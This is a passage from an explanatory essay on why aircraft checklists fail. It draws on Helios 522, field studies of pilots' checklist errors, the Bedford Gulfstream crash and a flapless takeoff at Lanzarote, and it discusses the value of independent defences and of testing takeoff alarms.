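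During the before-start checklist, the cabin altitude gauge could not show the mistake, because on the ground with the doors open the cabin has the same pressure as the air outside in either mode. The only signs were still the knob, the green light and a small gauge for the valve. The pilots had also just set up the cockpit, and anyone who believed he had dealt with the pressurisation panel a few minutes earlier would have expected to find it right.

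By the time the crew ran the after-takeoff checklist, a wrong pressurisation setting would show, because the cabin altitude was climbing with the aircraft. Helios's checklist covered pressurisation in a single line, "AIR COND & PRESS", and the response "SET" applied to both the air supply and the control of pressure. A pilot could check only the air-conditioning switches, find them correct and say "set" in good faith. Degani and Wiener had warned against such responses 15 years earlier.

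Boeing had since replaced the line with separate lines for engine bleeds (on) and packs (AUTO). Bleeds are the valves that take compressed air from the engines, and packs cool it for the cabin. Helios had taken over the aircraft from Deutsche BA and used that airline's manuals. Helios staff decided which revisions to adopt, and the AAIASB noted that they had not adopted this one.

The revision probably would not have saved the flight. The new wording was more precise, but it named only the air supply and no longer mentioned pressurisation at that point. A crew could have answered both lines correctly with the selector at MAN.

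A question about the cabin altitude would have been much harder to answer wrongly. Code7700's *Case Study Helios 522*, written for pilots, gives a normal cabin climb rate of about 300 feet a minute and advises a crew to level off and investigate if the rate is abnormal. At the normal rate, the cabin would have climbed about 1,600 feet in the five and a half minutes between takeoff and the first alarm, which sounds at a cabin altitude of about 10,000 feet.

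Another possible explanation is that the first officer rushed the check. His training record contains numerous remarks by instructors and examiners over five years about his checklist discipline, and in March 2005 one wrote, "Do not rush through check lists." Another had rated him above average six months earlier. Without a recording, nobody can tell whether he hurried this check or how closely the captain was following.

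### A horn with two meanings

The aircraft took off at 9:07 a.m. and was climbing through 12,040 feet (3,670 m) when the horn sounded at 9:12:38. On the 737, this horn was the takeoff warning on the ground, but in the air it could mean that the cabin altitude was too high. Pilots could tell the two meanings apart only by remembering that a takeoff warning can't sound in flight.

A minute and a half later, with the aircraft at nearly 16,000 feet and still climbing, the captain radioed his company. The dispatcher recalled him reporting "Take-off configuration warning on". Pilots have more reason to expect the takeoff warning, because they hear about it and test for it before departure, while few ever lose cabin pressure. The horn had started only five minutes after takeoff, which may have made it easier to mistake for the takeoff warning.

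The captain also reported a fault in the cooling of the cockpit's electronics. Fans blow air over this equipment, and a light marked OFF comes on if the airflow drops. Either a failed fan or air that is too thin can trigger the light. To tell which, a crew can switch to the alternate fan. If the first fan has failed, the light should go out within about five seconds. According to the dispatcher, the captain said that both the normal and the alternate cooling were "off line". If he had tried both, thin air was a more likely cause than a failed fan.

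The dispatcher put the engineer who had done the pressure test on the radio. The engineer told police that the captain said, "Both my equipment cooling lights are off." This made no sense to him, because the lights are normally off when the system is working. The captain may have meant that both OFF lights were on. When the engineer said that it was normal for the lights to be off, the captain replied, "They are not switched off."

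The engineer said that he then asked the captain to confirm that the pressurisation panel was set to AUTO. If so, someone had finally raised the right item, but the captain responded by asking where the cooling system's circuit breakers were. The AAIASB takes the AUTO question from the statement the engineer gave to police five days after the crash. His first statement was written on the day of the crash, and the AAIASB's summary of it goes from the cooling fans to the circuit breakers without mentioning AUTO. The engineer also had a stake in how people saw his work on that panel, so the AUTO question is less certain than the rest of the exchange.

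By then the pilots were running short of oxygen. Hypoxia weakens judgement before it causes collapse, and can make people overconfident. The AAIASB cited a 2005 survey by Smith of Australian Army helicopter crews who had flown at up to 10,000 feet, in which 45 percent reported trouble with calculations and 36 percent mental confusion. The Helios pilots could probably still reason when the horn began, but less well with every minute they kept climbing, which is why their first reading of the horn mattered so much. Code7700 advises crews to put on oxygen quickly when they troubleshoot a pressurisation problem, because it improves their thinking, but the pilots did not know they had one.

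The passengers' masks dropped automatically when the aircraft was at about 18,000 feet. The crew did not act on the cockpit indication that the masks had dropped. The captain's radio transmissions ended at 9:20, as the aircraft passed 28,900 feet.

The autopilot levelled off at 34,000 feet, followed the programmed route to Athens and began circling. Greek fighter pilots saw that the captain's seat was empty and that someone was slumped in the first officer's. At about 11:49 a person without an oxygen mask entered the cockpit and sat in the captain's seat. The left engine ran out of fuel almost immediately afterwards. The FAA's *Helios Airways Flight 52, HCY522* attributes the final descent to fuel starvation in both engines. The aircraft hit a hillside north-west of Athens airport at 12:03.

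### The Greek board's findings and the objections to them

The AAIASB sorted the causes into three groups. The direct causes were that the crew missed the selector's setting, misread the warnings and became incapacitated. The latent causes (weaknesses that existed before the flight) included poor management and safety culture at Helios, lax supervision by the Cypriot authorities, poor teamwork in the cockpit and Boeing's ineffective response to earlier pressurisation incidents. The third group, factors that "could have contributed", included the failure to return the selector to AUTO after the pressure test.

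In his statement, the engineer contradicted that last item, maintaining that he had reset the selector. Cyprus, whose aviation department the board had criticised, also commented on the draft and asked for its comments to be appended to the final report. The board said it had taken them into account, along with those of the United Kingdom and the United States.

Ranking the engineer's error below the crew's is defensible, because engineers have good reasons to move cockpit controls, and a preflight procedure that works only when they put everything back is a weak safeguard. The same reasoning also limits how much blame the pilots should bear. Three checks of one selector failed within a short time, but they were not independent, because the same people made them with the same expectation, on a panel that showed manual mode in green.

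Earlier pressurisation incidents on the 737 support the criticism of Boeing. The board reviewed several, including four involving Irish-registered aircraft and one in Norway in 2001. Defense Daily's *Helios Crash Report Highlights Hypoxia Born Of Human Error* called the 737's record "replete with precursors to the Helios event". If other crews had similar trouble, the layout of the controls and warnings deserved as much attention as the two pilots' habits.

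After the crash, the FAA issued a directive informing 737 crews of better procedures for setting up the pressurisation system before flight and for interpreting and responding to the horn. This addressed both errors, but the second only partly, because a pilot short of oxygen still had to remember that the same sound had two meanings.

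## Why practised crews answer without checking

Accident reports cover only the flights on which a missed check ended badly. Judging whether the crews at Dallas, Madrid and Larnaca were unusually careless also requires knowing how often other crews make the same errors and land safely. Researchers have tried to find out by sitting in the cockpit on ordinary airline flights and noting how pilots ran their checklists.

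### What Degani and Wiener saw

Degani and Wiener observed 42 crews on 72 flights, about 140 hours of flying, all at one American airline that used Boeing 737s and 757s. To avoid influencing the crews, they did not reveal the purpose of the study and took no notes during the flights. They also interviewed ten captains and five first officers. In *Cockpit Checklists*, the 1993 journal version of the study, they explained that they did not aim to produce statistics. They describe the kinds of error that occur but give few counts.

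Pilots often gave the correct answer as soon as they heard the item, without confirming that the control was set that way. This was most obvious when they were busy, such as on the approach to landing. In some cockpits the pilot reading the list never looked up from the card, so nobody cross-checked the answer.

Others did not read the card at all. On several night flights, a pilot took the card from its slot but recited the list from memory without turning on a light to read it. Some pilots still reached out and touched the card but no longer took it out to read. A flight engineer on a Boeing 727 ran the checklists from memory for a whole trip, with the card stuck in a crack at the edge of his panel.

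Some pilots seemed to know that their answers were unreliable. They hurried through all the challenges and responses, then looked over the controls to see whether their answers were right. Others told the interviewers that they ran a private checklist from memory just before takeoff. Degani and Wiener pointed out that these habits work only if the crew have spare time and nothing distracts them.

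Two of the six crews that Degani observed on the 757 ran none of the in-flight checklists on one leg. In both cases the captain was supposed to read them, and the first officer did not mention the omission. The leg was short, followed a long one and was the last of the day. The airline's 757 checklist was also very short, and Degani and Wiener thought this had tempted the crews to memorise it. So shortening a checklist does not guarantee that pilots will read it.

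### Sixty flights and 899 deviations

Dismukes and Berman measured such behaviour. Between 2005 and 2008 Berman, an airline pilot, observed 60 flights, 58 at two airlines and two at a third. He tried to record every time a crew didn't follow the airline's written procedures exactly, and whether anyone noticed. The researchers used the neutral word "deviations" because some were reasonable. For instance, a pilot might make a required callout late because he was listening to a controller.

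They counted 899 deviations, an average of 15 per flight. Of these, 314 were in operating the aircraft and 391 were in monitoring (keeping track of the aircraft and the other pilot's actions). The other 194, about three per flight, were in using checklists.

| Type of checklist deviation | Number | Trapped |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot skipped the flow and set the controls while reading the list | 48 | 1 |
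| Pilot answered without looking, before looking, or wrongly | 43 | 7 |
| Pilot left out an item, or did it incompletely or incorrectly | 42 | 6 |
| Pilot started the checklist at a bad time | 31 | 4 |
| Pilot ran the checklist from memory | 17 | 0 |
| Pilot did not call for the checklist | 13 | 10 |
| Total | 194 | 28 |

A pilot who skips the flow uses the challenge-and-response checklist as a do-list, and may never do the items that are in the flow but not on the checklist. One checklist repeated nearly everything in the flow, so pilots may have seen little point in doing both.

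One of the 43 bad answers came from a first officer who did not look up from the card to verify switches on the overhead panel. Another came from a captain who answered "on" for an air supply valve that was off. He may have looked straight at it, so the category probably includes pilots who looked but didn't notice the wrong setting, as well as those who never looked.

Pilots missed some items because they were interrupted, and others because they put them off and then forgot them. But in many cases Berman saw nothing disturb the crew. The captain of Continental 1943 likewise skipped the hydraulics item during a quiet descent.

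Crews caught only 28 of the 194 checklist deviations, or 14 percent. They did best when a pilot failed to call for a checklist, because the other pilot usually suggested running it. Nobody objected to a checklist run from memory. But a deviation does not always leave a system set wrongly, since a pilot who recites a list may have set everything correctly. The 62 cases in which a crew did set a system wrongly are a better measure of how well the safeguards worked. Someone caught the error in 32 of them, which is still a low rate.

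Rank also affected how often monitoring pilots caught the flying pilot's deviations. Captains caught 27.9 percent and first officers caught 12.1 percent. The observations could not show whether first officers noticed fewer deviations or spoke up less often. In simulator research that Dismukes and Berman cite, pilots of both ranks most often said they had stayed silent because the error was minor. The second most common reason was that they had not noticed it.

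Dismukes and Berman's estimate that crews erred in well under one percent of opportunities depends on what counts as an opportunity. One airline's ten checklists contained 197 challenges and responses, so an average of 3.2 deviations per flight would be about 1.6 percent. The estimate is below one percent because it counts the several ways a pilot can get each item wrong, such as using the wrong words or not looking. By either count, pilots handled nearly every item properly, but there are so many items that about two-thirds of the flights had at least one checklist deviation.

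The researchers traced the consequences of 518 deviations on 31 of the flights and found that 89 percent had no visible effect beyond weakening a safeguard. Another 44 left the aircraft in a state that the crew had to correct, such as a wrong speed or a wrongly set system.

Only one observer could go on each flight, so nobody could test whether a second one would have recorded the same things. Berman judged where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads. He would have missed a failure to check if the pilot faced the panel while looking at something else, and might have wrongly counted one if the pilot moved only his eyes. He recorded more checklist deviations on the aircraft he knew best, and was sometimes too busy writing to see everything. The crews also knew he was observing them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

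The categories are less firm than the table suggests. Dismukes and Berman (2008) sorted the same 194 deviations differently in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, counting 36 answers given without looking and 50 omitted items. Two years later the counts were 43 and 42. The study is good evidence that all six types occur on normal flights, but weak evidence about which is the most common.

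### Four ways to give a false answer honestly

Berman did not ask the pilots about their deviations. He and Dismukes proposed explanations from research on skilled performance and called them "somewhat speculative". Four of the causes they suggested could lead an honest pilot to report a setting he had not checked, or to believe he had finished a list when he had not.

One reason is that the answer becomes automatic. A person who hears "How are you?" may say "Fine, thanks" before considering how he is. After thousands of flights, the word "flaps" can prompt a reply in the same way. Pilots told Degani and Wiener that checklists often became a "sing-song". Barshi (2021), a NASA psychologist, compared it in a column for the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine to changing gear in a car, which an experienced driver does without thinking. Similarly, a pilot flying by hand might not remember why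 he had just moved the controls. Barshi thinks the same pilot would be upset to learn that he had said "set" without looking at the flaps. Automatic speech would explain how Delta 1141's first officer could answer in less than a second.

A pilot may also look at the control and see what he expects to see, just as people rereading their own letters miss a repeated word because they know what they meant to write. Degani and Wiener quote a report from a crew whose aircraft broke its tow bar during pushback. A valve between two hydraulic systems was open, so the nosewheel steering had pressure when it should have had none. The flight engineer had answered that the valve was closed, and the captain had told the ground crew the same. The only explanation the reporting pilot could suggest was that you look at the switch and gauge before every departure, "and you may expect to see them closed and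 zero".

Hurrying makes this worse. According to Dismukes and Berman, a person who looks at something for less than three-tenths of a second does not take it in properly. A pilot could therefore glance at the right gauge and still not read it.

Pilots can also answer wrongly from memory. Someone who takes a pill every morning may clearly remember swallowing it, but the memory may be from yesterday. Psychologists call this source memory confusion. Pilots are prone to it because they set the same controls several times a day. Barshi adds that tiredness makes the flights harder to tell apart. A pilot who believes he has just set the flaps has little reason to look at them again. The Spanair crew may have had such a memory from their first departure.

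The last explanation concerns prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later, such as buying milk on the way home. People tend to forget unless something reminds them, such as passing the shop. A pilot who stops halfway through a checklist likewise has to remember to return to it. Barshi writes that speech causes most interruptions in the cockpit, and people find speech hard to ignore.

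In 1983 both engines of a Republic Airlines MD-82 stopped at 35,000 feet (10,700 m) over Utah. The wing tanks were empty, although the centre tank held enough fuel for the flight. Shortly after takeoff the captain had called for the climb checklist earlier than usual, and the first officer planned to pause partway through until it was time to retract the flaps. The order to retract them came while he was still reading, followed by a radio call. He then carried on with the list, but later thought he had probably left the centre tank's pumps off. The crew restarted the engines at about 12,000 feet.

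Some airlines told their pilots to say "hold" and name the item whenever something interrupted a checklist. Most of the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed said they rarely did so. Pilots also invent their own reminders. Many switch on the taxi light when the tower clears them to land, so that they can check later whether they have clearance. Berman saw several pilots do this, but only one looked at the switch again before landing.

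The evidence for these explanations varies. Laboratory research shows that people make more mistakes when they respond faster. Barshi reports that NASA has tracked pilots' eyes and found that pilots sometimes don't look, and sometimes look without seeing. Dodhia and Dismukes studied interruptions directly and, according to Dismukes and Berman's 2008 summary, found that people often form no clear intention to resume an interrupted task and then have nothing to remind them of it.

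The evidence that pilots confuse one flight with another is weaker. Dismukes and Berman took that idea from general research on memory and offered it as a possible cause, but wrote that their conjectures about the cockpit still needed to be tested in experiments. Even a well-tested explanation cannot establish which error a crew made on a particular flight, because the different errors can all sound the same on a recording.

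### The case that any crew would be vulnerable

Investigators blamed 27 major American airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 mainly on the crew. In five of them, according to Dismukes and Berman's 2008 count, the crew forgot a task critical to the flight and the checklist did not catch it. The count can't show how likely a forgotten task is to cause an accident, because nobody knows how many crews forgot one and landed safely.

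The strongest argument against blaming the crews is in *The Limits of Expertise* (Dismukes, Berman and Loukopoulos, 2006), which reviews the NTSB's reports on 19 crew-error accidents between 1991 and 2000. For each accident, the book examines why any airline crew might have done the same thing, knowing only what that crew knew.

The researchers argue that a missed clue looks obvious to investigators because they know how the flight ended, while the crew had to act on what they could see at the time. They also argue that experts who can normally do a task will sometimes get it wrong, because the task, the information and their own attention vary slightly from day to day. Usually someone else catches these slips, or nothing comes of them. A slip becomes dangerous when it coincides with something else, such as an interruption or an equipment fault. On this view, a fatal mistake is not in itself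 evidence that the pilot was careless or unskilled.

Dismukes and colleagues also say that "complacency" does not explain an error. They have a point, because the word often restates that a pilot did not check something but does not explain why.

The 60 observed flights partly support them. Berman saw errors much like those in accident reports, though all the flights landed safely. Pilots in their first year on an aircraft type made no more deviations than others, so a lack of experience on the type was not the main problem. But these pilots worked for airlines that hired only experienced people, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

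Late flights did not have more errors, although they should have if time pressure causes errors. Crews also differed. Berman saw two checklist deviations or fewer on 31 flights and between three and 13 on the other 29. Crews that made more deviations before takeoff also tended to make more afterwards, with a correlation of 0.54. Some of the variation may have come from the flights or the observer, but Dismukes and Berman thought that some crews followed procedures more closely than others.

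The 2006 review's method also has a weakness, because anyone who asks why a crew might have been vulnerable will usually find a reason. A fairer test would put many crews in the same situation and count how many made the same mistake. The researchers acknowledged that there was little information on whether the accident crews had behaved unusually.

### Bedford and the case for discipline

On 31 May 2014, the pilots of a Gulfstream G-IV business jet tried to take off from Hanscom Field in Bedford, Massachusetts, with the gust lock on. The lock holds the control surfaces still to prevent wind damage while the aircraft is parked. The pilots abandoned the takeoff too late, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway and burned. All seven people on board died, according to the NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015).

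Before takeoff, pilots are supposed to move the flight controls as far as they will go in each direction. If the Gulfstream's pilots had done so, they would have found that the controls were locked. A flight recorder registers these movements, though not a glance at a gauge, and the Gulfstream's recorder also held data from earlier flights. The NTSB found that the crew had skipped or cut short the check before 98 percent of their previous 175 takeoffs.

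The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Lack Of Pre-Takeoff Control Checks* (2015) listed the crew's control checks by takeoff number. The crew did two complete checks and 16 partial ones in 176 takeoffs, the last of which was the accident. Twelve of the 18, including both complete ones, came in the first 50 takeoffs. The rate then fell from about one takeoff in four to about one in twenty.

In a later safety alert, the NTSB called the omission "intentional, habitual noncompliance". T. Bella Dinh-Zarr, the NTSB's vice chairman, said that complacency "does not have a place in the cockpit", according to AOPA's *Gulfstream crew attempted fatal takeoff with controls locked*. *Lessons from Bedford* (2016), in the trade magazine Business & Commercial Aviation, called the NTSB's phrase charitable, because the crew had also failed to release the lock before starting the engines, to check the elevator at 60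 knots, and to reject the takeoff when the engines did not reach takeoff thrust.

This is the best case for blaming poor discipline. The two pilots hardly ever moved the controls to test them, and neither insisted on doing so. Expectation can make a pilot misread a setting, but it doesn't explain why they left out a simple physical action on flight after flight.

Even so, the decline in their checks resembles a pattern that Dismukes and Berman describe. The control is nearly always set correctly, so skipping the check usually makes no difference, and the pilot gets no sign that his habits are getting worse. Degani and Wiener compare this to wearing a seat belt, since most drives without one end safely. The Bedford pilots may have stopped checking gradually, without ever deciding to. But they had flown together for 12 years, and the recorder covers only the last part of that time, so nobody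 can say when the habit began.

The word "intentional" goes beyond the recorder data, which show that the pilots did not move the controls but not what they were thinking. The same safety alert links omitted steps to interruptions, time pressure and divided attention. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that, besides the crew, the NTSB faulted Gulfstream for a throttle safeguard that did not prevent the takeoff, and the FAA for approving the design without noticing the fault.

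The NTSB also asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) to organise a study of whether other crews skipped the check. *Business Aviation Compliance with Manufacturer-Required Flight Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) used recorder data from 143,756 flights between 2013 and 2015, with the operators' identities removed. The researchers counted a check as valid only if the crew had moved every control the manufacturer specified from stop to stop. According to NBAA's summary, crews made only a partial check before 15 percent of the flights and no valid check before another 2 percent. The trade publication AIN's *NBAA 18 Bizjet Crews Don't Do Pre-Takeoff Control Checks* (2016) gives slightly higher figures, including 16 percent for partial checks.

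The Bedford crew began 98 percent of their flights without a complete check, compared with about one in six business flights in the study. That gap makes it hard to argue that any crew would have done the same, but one in six is still too many to dismiss the problem as the fault of one reckless pair. The averages don't show whether most pilots sometimes cut the check short or a minority nearly always did. The data also came from operators that routinely monitor their flight recorders, and those that do not may have worse habits.

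The two sides are partly talking about different errors. Skipping a required action on nearly every flight is a matter of discipline, whatever started the habit, and an operator can find it in the recorder data and correct it. A pilot who misreads a gauge does not know he has made a mistake, so telling him to be more disciplined will not help much. Of the accidents covered earlier, Helios 522 best fits the second kind of error. Delta 1141, with its cockpit chatter and instant answer, has features of both.

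Dismukes and Berman also regard discipline as essential but not sufficient, and they do not excuse pilots who run checklists from memory. They cite an earlier study of airline flights in which Klinect and colleagues classed 54 percent of the errors they saw as intentional noncompliance. Dismukes and Berman doubted that an observer could reliably tell which errors were deliberate, and made no such count themselves.

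### Slowing the check down

If practice makes checks automatic, more of the same practice will not fix the problem. Barshi calls this a paradox, because airlines want pilots who work quickly and smoothly, yet a checklist requires them to work slowly and think about each item.

Pilots can slow down by pointing at each control as they check it. Berman watched a first officer point to each overhead switch as he called it out, which drew both pilots' attention to the actual setting. Degani and Wiener recommend touching or pointing to controls for the same reason. Dismukes and Berman also suggest that airlines split up items that cover several controls. Some pilots answered "Hydraulics" after checking only the pump switches, when they should have checked the pressure gauges too. Having to name both would make it harder to leave one out, but splitting items lengthens the list and gives pilots more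 chances to miss something.

Captains can make it easier for first officers to object. Some tell a new colleague at the start of a trip that they expect to make mistakes and want to hear about them. In simulator training, an instructor can secretly ask one pilot to make an error and see whether the other catches it. This gives pilots feedback that normal flights rarely provide. Dismukes and Berman had not tested whether these methods reduce errors and called for research to find out.

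In 2021, Barshi wrote that NASA's confidential reporting system was receiving more reports of checklist errors. Some crews had reached the runway without the right flap setting, and others had climbed away without turning on the air-conditioning units that pressurise the cabin. He gave no figures, and because reporting is voluntary, an increase could also mean that more pilots were willing to report errors.

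## When the checklist fails, what else stops the takeoff

In January 2008 the crew of a Bombardier CRJ200, a small regional jet, began takeoff from a major airport in the American Midwest without setting the flaps. They had left out the same checklist as the Northwest crew at Detroit two decades earlier. This time an automatic "config flaps" warning sounded and the pilots stopped safely, according to AeroSafety World (2008).

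Flights like that one seldom lead to a long investigation, so in nearly all the well-known cases a second defence failed too. *Double Trouble* (Baron, 2012) compares four crashes after flapless takeoffs, at Detroit, Dallas, Madrid and Medan, Indonesia, where the crash of a Boeing 737 killed 149 people in 2005. The alarm failed in the first three and possibly at Medan, where the cockpit recorder picked up no horn. Baron argues that working alarms could have prevented all four crashes. He is probably right, but four crashes can't show how often crews forget the flaps and something else stops the takeoff.

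### An open breaker at Lanzarote

On 5 June 2007 an MD-83, a model closely related to the one that crashed at Madrid, took off from Lanzarote for Barcelona with 140 passengers and its flaps and slats retracted. It stalled, but the crew recovered. The alarm that should have warned them did not sound, and *Report IN-022/2007* (2009), by Spain's CIAIAC, traces this to a test of the strobe lights.

To test the strobes on the ground, mechanics open a circuit breaker called K-33. This cuts power to the ground-sensing relays, including R2-5, so the aircraft's systems switch to flight mode and the strobes flash. They should then close the breaker, but in Madrid on the night of 4 June they left it open, which disabled the takeoff warning.

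Boeing asked for this test every 450 flight hours, but the company maintaining the aircraft did it at least every three days. The white band that marks an open breaker had turned grey from so much handling. The company's mechanics had also left K-33 open the night before. That time, another crew noticed a string of fault indications while taxiing, returned to the stand and waited several hours for a repair. The mechanics closed the breaker, but to explain the delay they blamed damaged wires when they filled in the technical log. They later admitted that they had found no damaged wires. The entry hid their real mistake, which they repeated the following night.

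The crew who took the aircraft to Lanzarote saw the same indications. One of them, a failure light for the stall warning, should have stopped the flight. The copilot tried to reset the systems but could not, because the breaker was still open. During the takeoff from Madrid, the autothrottle pulled the throttles back because the heated temperature probe had lowered the thrust target. The pilots pushed them forward by hand and continued the takeoff.

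At Lanzarote the copilot lost his cue to set the flaps when the crew had to ask the tower which of two aircraft should taxi first. He had about five minutes to complete three sets of checks from memory, work the radio and help the captain taxi. The captain didn't call for any of the checklists. A radio exchange about a possible collision then distracted the copilot again. CIAIAC counted at least six successive omissions, besides the ignored fault indications. Both pilots had also skipped the checks for open breakers and a working takeoff warning at both Madrid and Lanzarote.

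The copilot raised the nose at about 145 knots, although the stall speed without flaps or slats was 161. The stick shaker started and the aircraft rolled to 63° one way and 60° the other, losing as much as 140 feet (43 m) in a single roll. The crew pushed the throttles fully forward and held the nose steady, and the rolling stopped once they passed 200 knots. They returned to Lanzarote with nobody hurt and the aircraft undamaged. The Spanair crew at Madrid, by contrast, briefly reduced thrust and let the nose rise to 18°, so the handling probably made a difference, but the Lanzarote crew also needed a lot of luck to survive banks of 60° that close to the ground.

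CIAIAC named the crew's poor checklist discipline as the cause. The previous day's crew had faced the same indications in the same aircraft and turned back, which supports that finding. But the operator, an Austrian charter company, MAP, had prepared its pilots badly. It hired them for the summer season, and the captain's classroom training took one day. Neither pilot had the expanded checklists, which explained how to verify each item and who should do it. After the incident, MAP announced that it would add the flaps to its after-start and taxi checklists, although both already included them.

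MAP said that crews had also found the same breaker open on other MD aircraft that summer, after maintenance by different companies in several European countries.

### Counting the flights that did not crash

For its Madrid investigation, CIAIAC searched NASA's confidential reporting system and listed 51 cases involving a takeoff warning. In 27 of them, the crew had tried to take off with the aircraft wrongly configured. Fifteen of those were on Boeing 737s, and something had interrupted the normal procedures every time. In one 737 report, a tripped circuit breaker had silenced the warning, and the first officer extended the flaps only after the aircraft had left the ground.

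A wider search, covering 1988 to 2009, found 365 takeoff and initial climb reports in which the flaps were a relevant factor. In 88 of them, a takeoff warning had sounded because of a wrong flap setting. Neither this search nor the list of 51 shows how often the alarm catches flap errors. The other reports in the wider search may include jammed flaps, or settings that the pilots noticed themselves, and CIAIAC was looking for cases with a warning when it made that list.

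The FAA's *Importance of Standard Operating Procedures (SOP)* (2008), published after the Madrid crash, lists 49 accidents and incidents worldwide since 1968 involving wrong takeoff settings, with 392 deaths. The death toll must be incomplete, because the crashes at Detroit, Dallas, Buenos Aires, Medan and Madrid alone killed about 540 people.

Flight recorder data are a better source, because they don't depend on a pilot choosing to file a report. An American programme that pools these data from airlines, along with pilots' reports, looked for takeoffs with wrongly set flaps. The FAA's *Part 121 Operators Flap Misconfiguration Events* called them rare. According to the passage quoted by NBAA (2014), about half ended in a rejected takeoff, and in the rest the crew continued the takeoff while the flaps moved. So a crew who discover the mistake during the takeoff roll may try to fix it without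 stopping.

The data also confirmed several cases of aircraft lining up for takeoff with no flaps. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which brings together American regulators, airlines, manufacturers and pilots, set up a group in 2015 to study them. The group's *Takeoff Misconfiguration Joint Safety Analysis and Implementation Team Final Report* (2018) called the takeoff warning a key barrier. Crews most often reported catching the error because of the warning, and next most often during a flow or an ordinary look around the cockpit.

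CAST's *Procedures for Takeoff Configuration* (2022) found that crews were more likely to attempt a flapless takeoff in winter, when running over an hour late, and when they waited until after taxiing began to set the flaps. Pilots mostly blamed distraction or their workload. On Berman's 60 flights, late crews made no more errors than others, but 60 flights are too few to reveal much about an error this rare, so CAST's result on lateness deserves more weight here. Spanair 5022 was almost an hour and a half late.

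In April 2022, CAST closed its request for airlines to revise their procedures, relying on what the airlines had told it. It did not publish the rate of attempts to take off without flaps before or after the request, so the closure is evidence that airlines acted but not that the number of attempts fell.

### What independence buys

Suppose that a crew forgets the flaps on one flight in 1,000, that the checklist misses the omission one time in 10, and that the takeoff warning is dead on one flight in 100. These figures are only for illustration. If the three failures have nothing to do with each other, their probabilities multiply:

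1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

One flight in a million would then take off without flaps. The checklist reduces the rate of such takeoffs by a factor of ten, and the alarm reduces it by a further factor of a hundred.

But the interruption that makes a pilot forget the flaps may also make him skip the checklist item. If it does so in half the cases where the flaps are forgotten, the checklist misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, or 55 percent.

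| Assumption | Checklist misses the omission | Warning dead | Flapless takeoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failures independent | 10% | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Half of omissions also defeat the checklist | 55% | 1% | about 1 in 180,000 |
| Every omission also defeats the checklist | 100% | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| As above, with the breaker already open | 100% | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

Having the same crew read the checklist more times may add little. If two extra checks each caught nine omissions in ten and were independent, they would cut the rate from one in a million to one in 100 million. If a single interruption defeated every check, the rate would be one in 100,000. The Lanzarote crew had several chances to notice that the flaps were not set, but one copilot was doing all the checks from memory, under the same pressure.

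The last row of the table is close to what happened at Lanzarote. The breaker had nothing to do with the crew's distraction, but a crew who skip checklists also skip the test that would reveal that the alarm isn't working. The same habit therefore weakened two defences that seem separate.

The assumed figures may be too optimistic. The crews Berman studied caught only about half of the systems they had set wrongly, and the FAA's survey of Boeing 727s found 35 faulty alarms among 1,190 aircraft, or about 3 percent.

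An added check helps most when it fails for different reasons from the others. Baron suggests that controllers say "check configuration" when they clear an aircraft for takeoff, and that flight attendants learn to look at the flaps during their final walk through the cabin. A flight attendant would see the wing separately from the pilots and wouldn't rely on reading the flap lever. The controller's phrase would only remind the pilots to look, and after a few thousand repetitions they might answer it as automatically as any checklist item. Baron doesn't report a trial of either idea.

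In 2009 the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) advised airlines to have ground staff check the flaps before the aircraft taxied. After airlines commented, it dropped the advice in a revised bulletin, *Monitoring of Take-Off Slats/Flaps Settings during Departure* (2011), which it has since withdrawn. The revision kept the advice to set the flaps before taxiing, when crews are less busy. CAST recommends the same, but it isn't always possible. Some manufacturers want the flaps kept up on slushy taxiways, where debris can damage them, and told CAST they could not change this.

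### Testing the alarm before every flight

A crew may not notice that an alarm has failed until they need it, so its reliability depends heavily on how often someone tests it. The FAA once accepted about one failure per 1,000 flight hours. An alarm with that failure rate, tested every 200 hours, would on average be dead at about 9 percent of takeoffs. If the crew tested it half an hour before each takeoff, only a failure in that half hour could go undetected, and the figure would fall to about 0.05 percent.

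Douglas, which built the MD-80, sent airlines a telex a month after the Detroit crash recommending a test of the alarm before every flight. An FAA working group made the same non-binding recommendation, but pointed out that a full test was practically impossible and that the alarm could still fail afterwards.

The FAA's mandatory measures dealt mostly with equipment. It ordered tests of the takeoff alarms on nearly 1,800 Boeing 727s and 737s within 200 flight hours and every 200 hours after that, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tests on Jetliner Takeoff Alarms Ordered by FAA*. In 1990 it made operators of the DC-9 and MD-80 modify the warning so that it no longer sounded needlessly when crews taxied on one engine. The NTSB's *Northwest Airlines Flight 255, McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, N312RC* recommended a light to show that the warning system had lost power. In November 1988 the FAA proposed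 a similar light for about 3,700 airliners, according to the Los Angeles Times.

By 2008 the telex had lost much of its effect. Defense Daily reported that Spanair's crews could skip the alarm test after the first flight of the day if at least one pilot had stayed aboard. CIAIAC looked at five other European airlines flying the same family of aircraft and found that only three tested the alarm before each flight.

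After the Madrid crash, EASA required crews of the DC-9, MD-80, MD-90 and Boeing 717 to test the takeoff warning before engine start on every flight. Directive 2008-0197, issued on 29 October 2008, added the test to the aircraft manuals. Crews push both throttles forward and listen for the warning, according to FlightGlobal. EASA acted partly because some airlines had come to run the test less often than Douglas intended.

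In the United States, the FAA published an alert, SAFO 08021, a week later. It advised airlines to review their procedures and made the general case for following them, but airlines did not have to comply. In 2009 the NTSB asked the FAA to require the test on the same aircraft before every flight. In March 2010 the FAA issued a notice, InFO 10002, directing airlines to a web page of guidance on checklist design, training and catching errors.

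The European rule addressed the fault more directly. It would have required a test at Lanzarote, where the alarm was already not working, though a crew who ignored their existing checklist might have ignored the new rule too. At Madrid, it would have helped only if the alarm had failed before the second departure.

Testing the takeoff warning also helps only if the crew act on the result. In July 2009 the crew of an MD-87 taxiing at Palma de Mallorca saw the temperature probe overheating and remembered the Madrid crash. They tested the takeoff warning and it failed. They checked the flaps with unusual care, confirmed that the aircraft was correctly set, and flew to Barcelona without a working alarm. The check made the risk small, but the alarm would not have warned them if they had made a mistake later. Mechanics in Barcelona replaced relay R2-5 and the overheating stopped.

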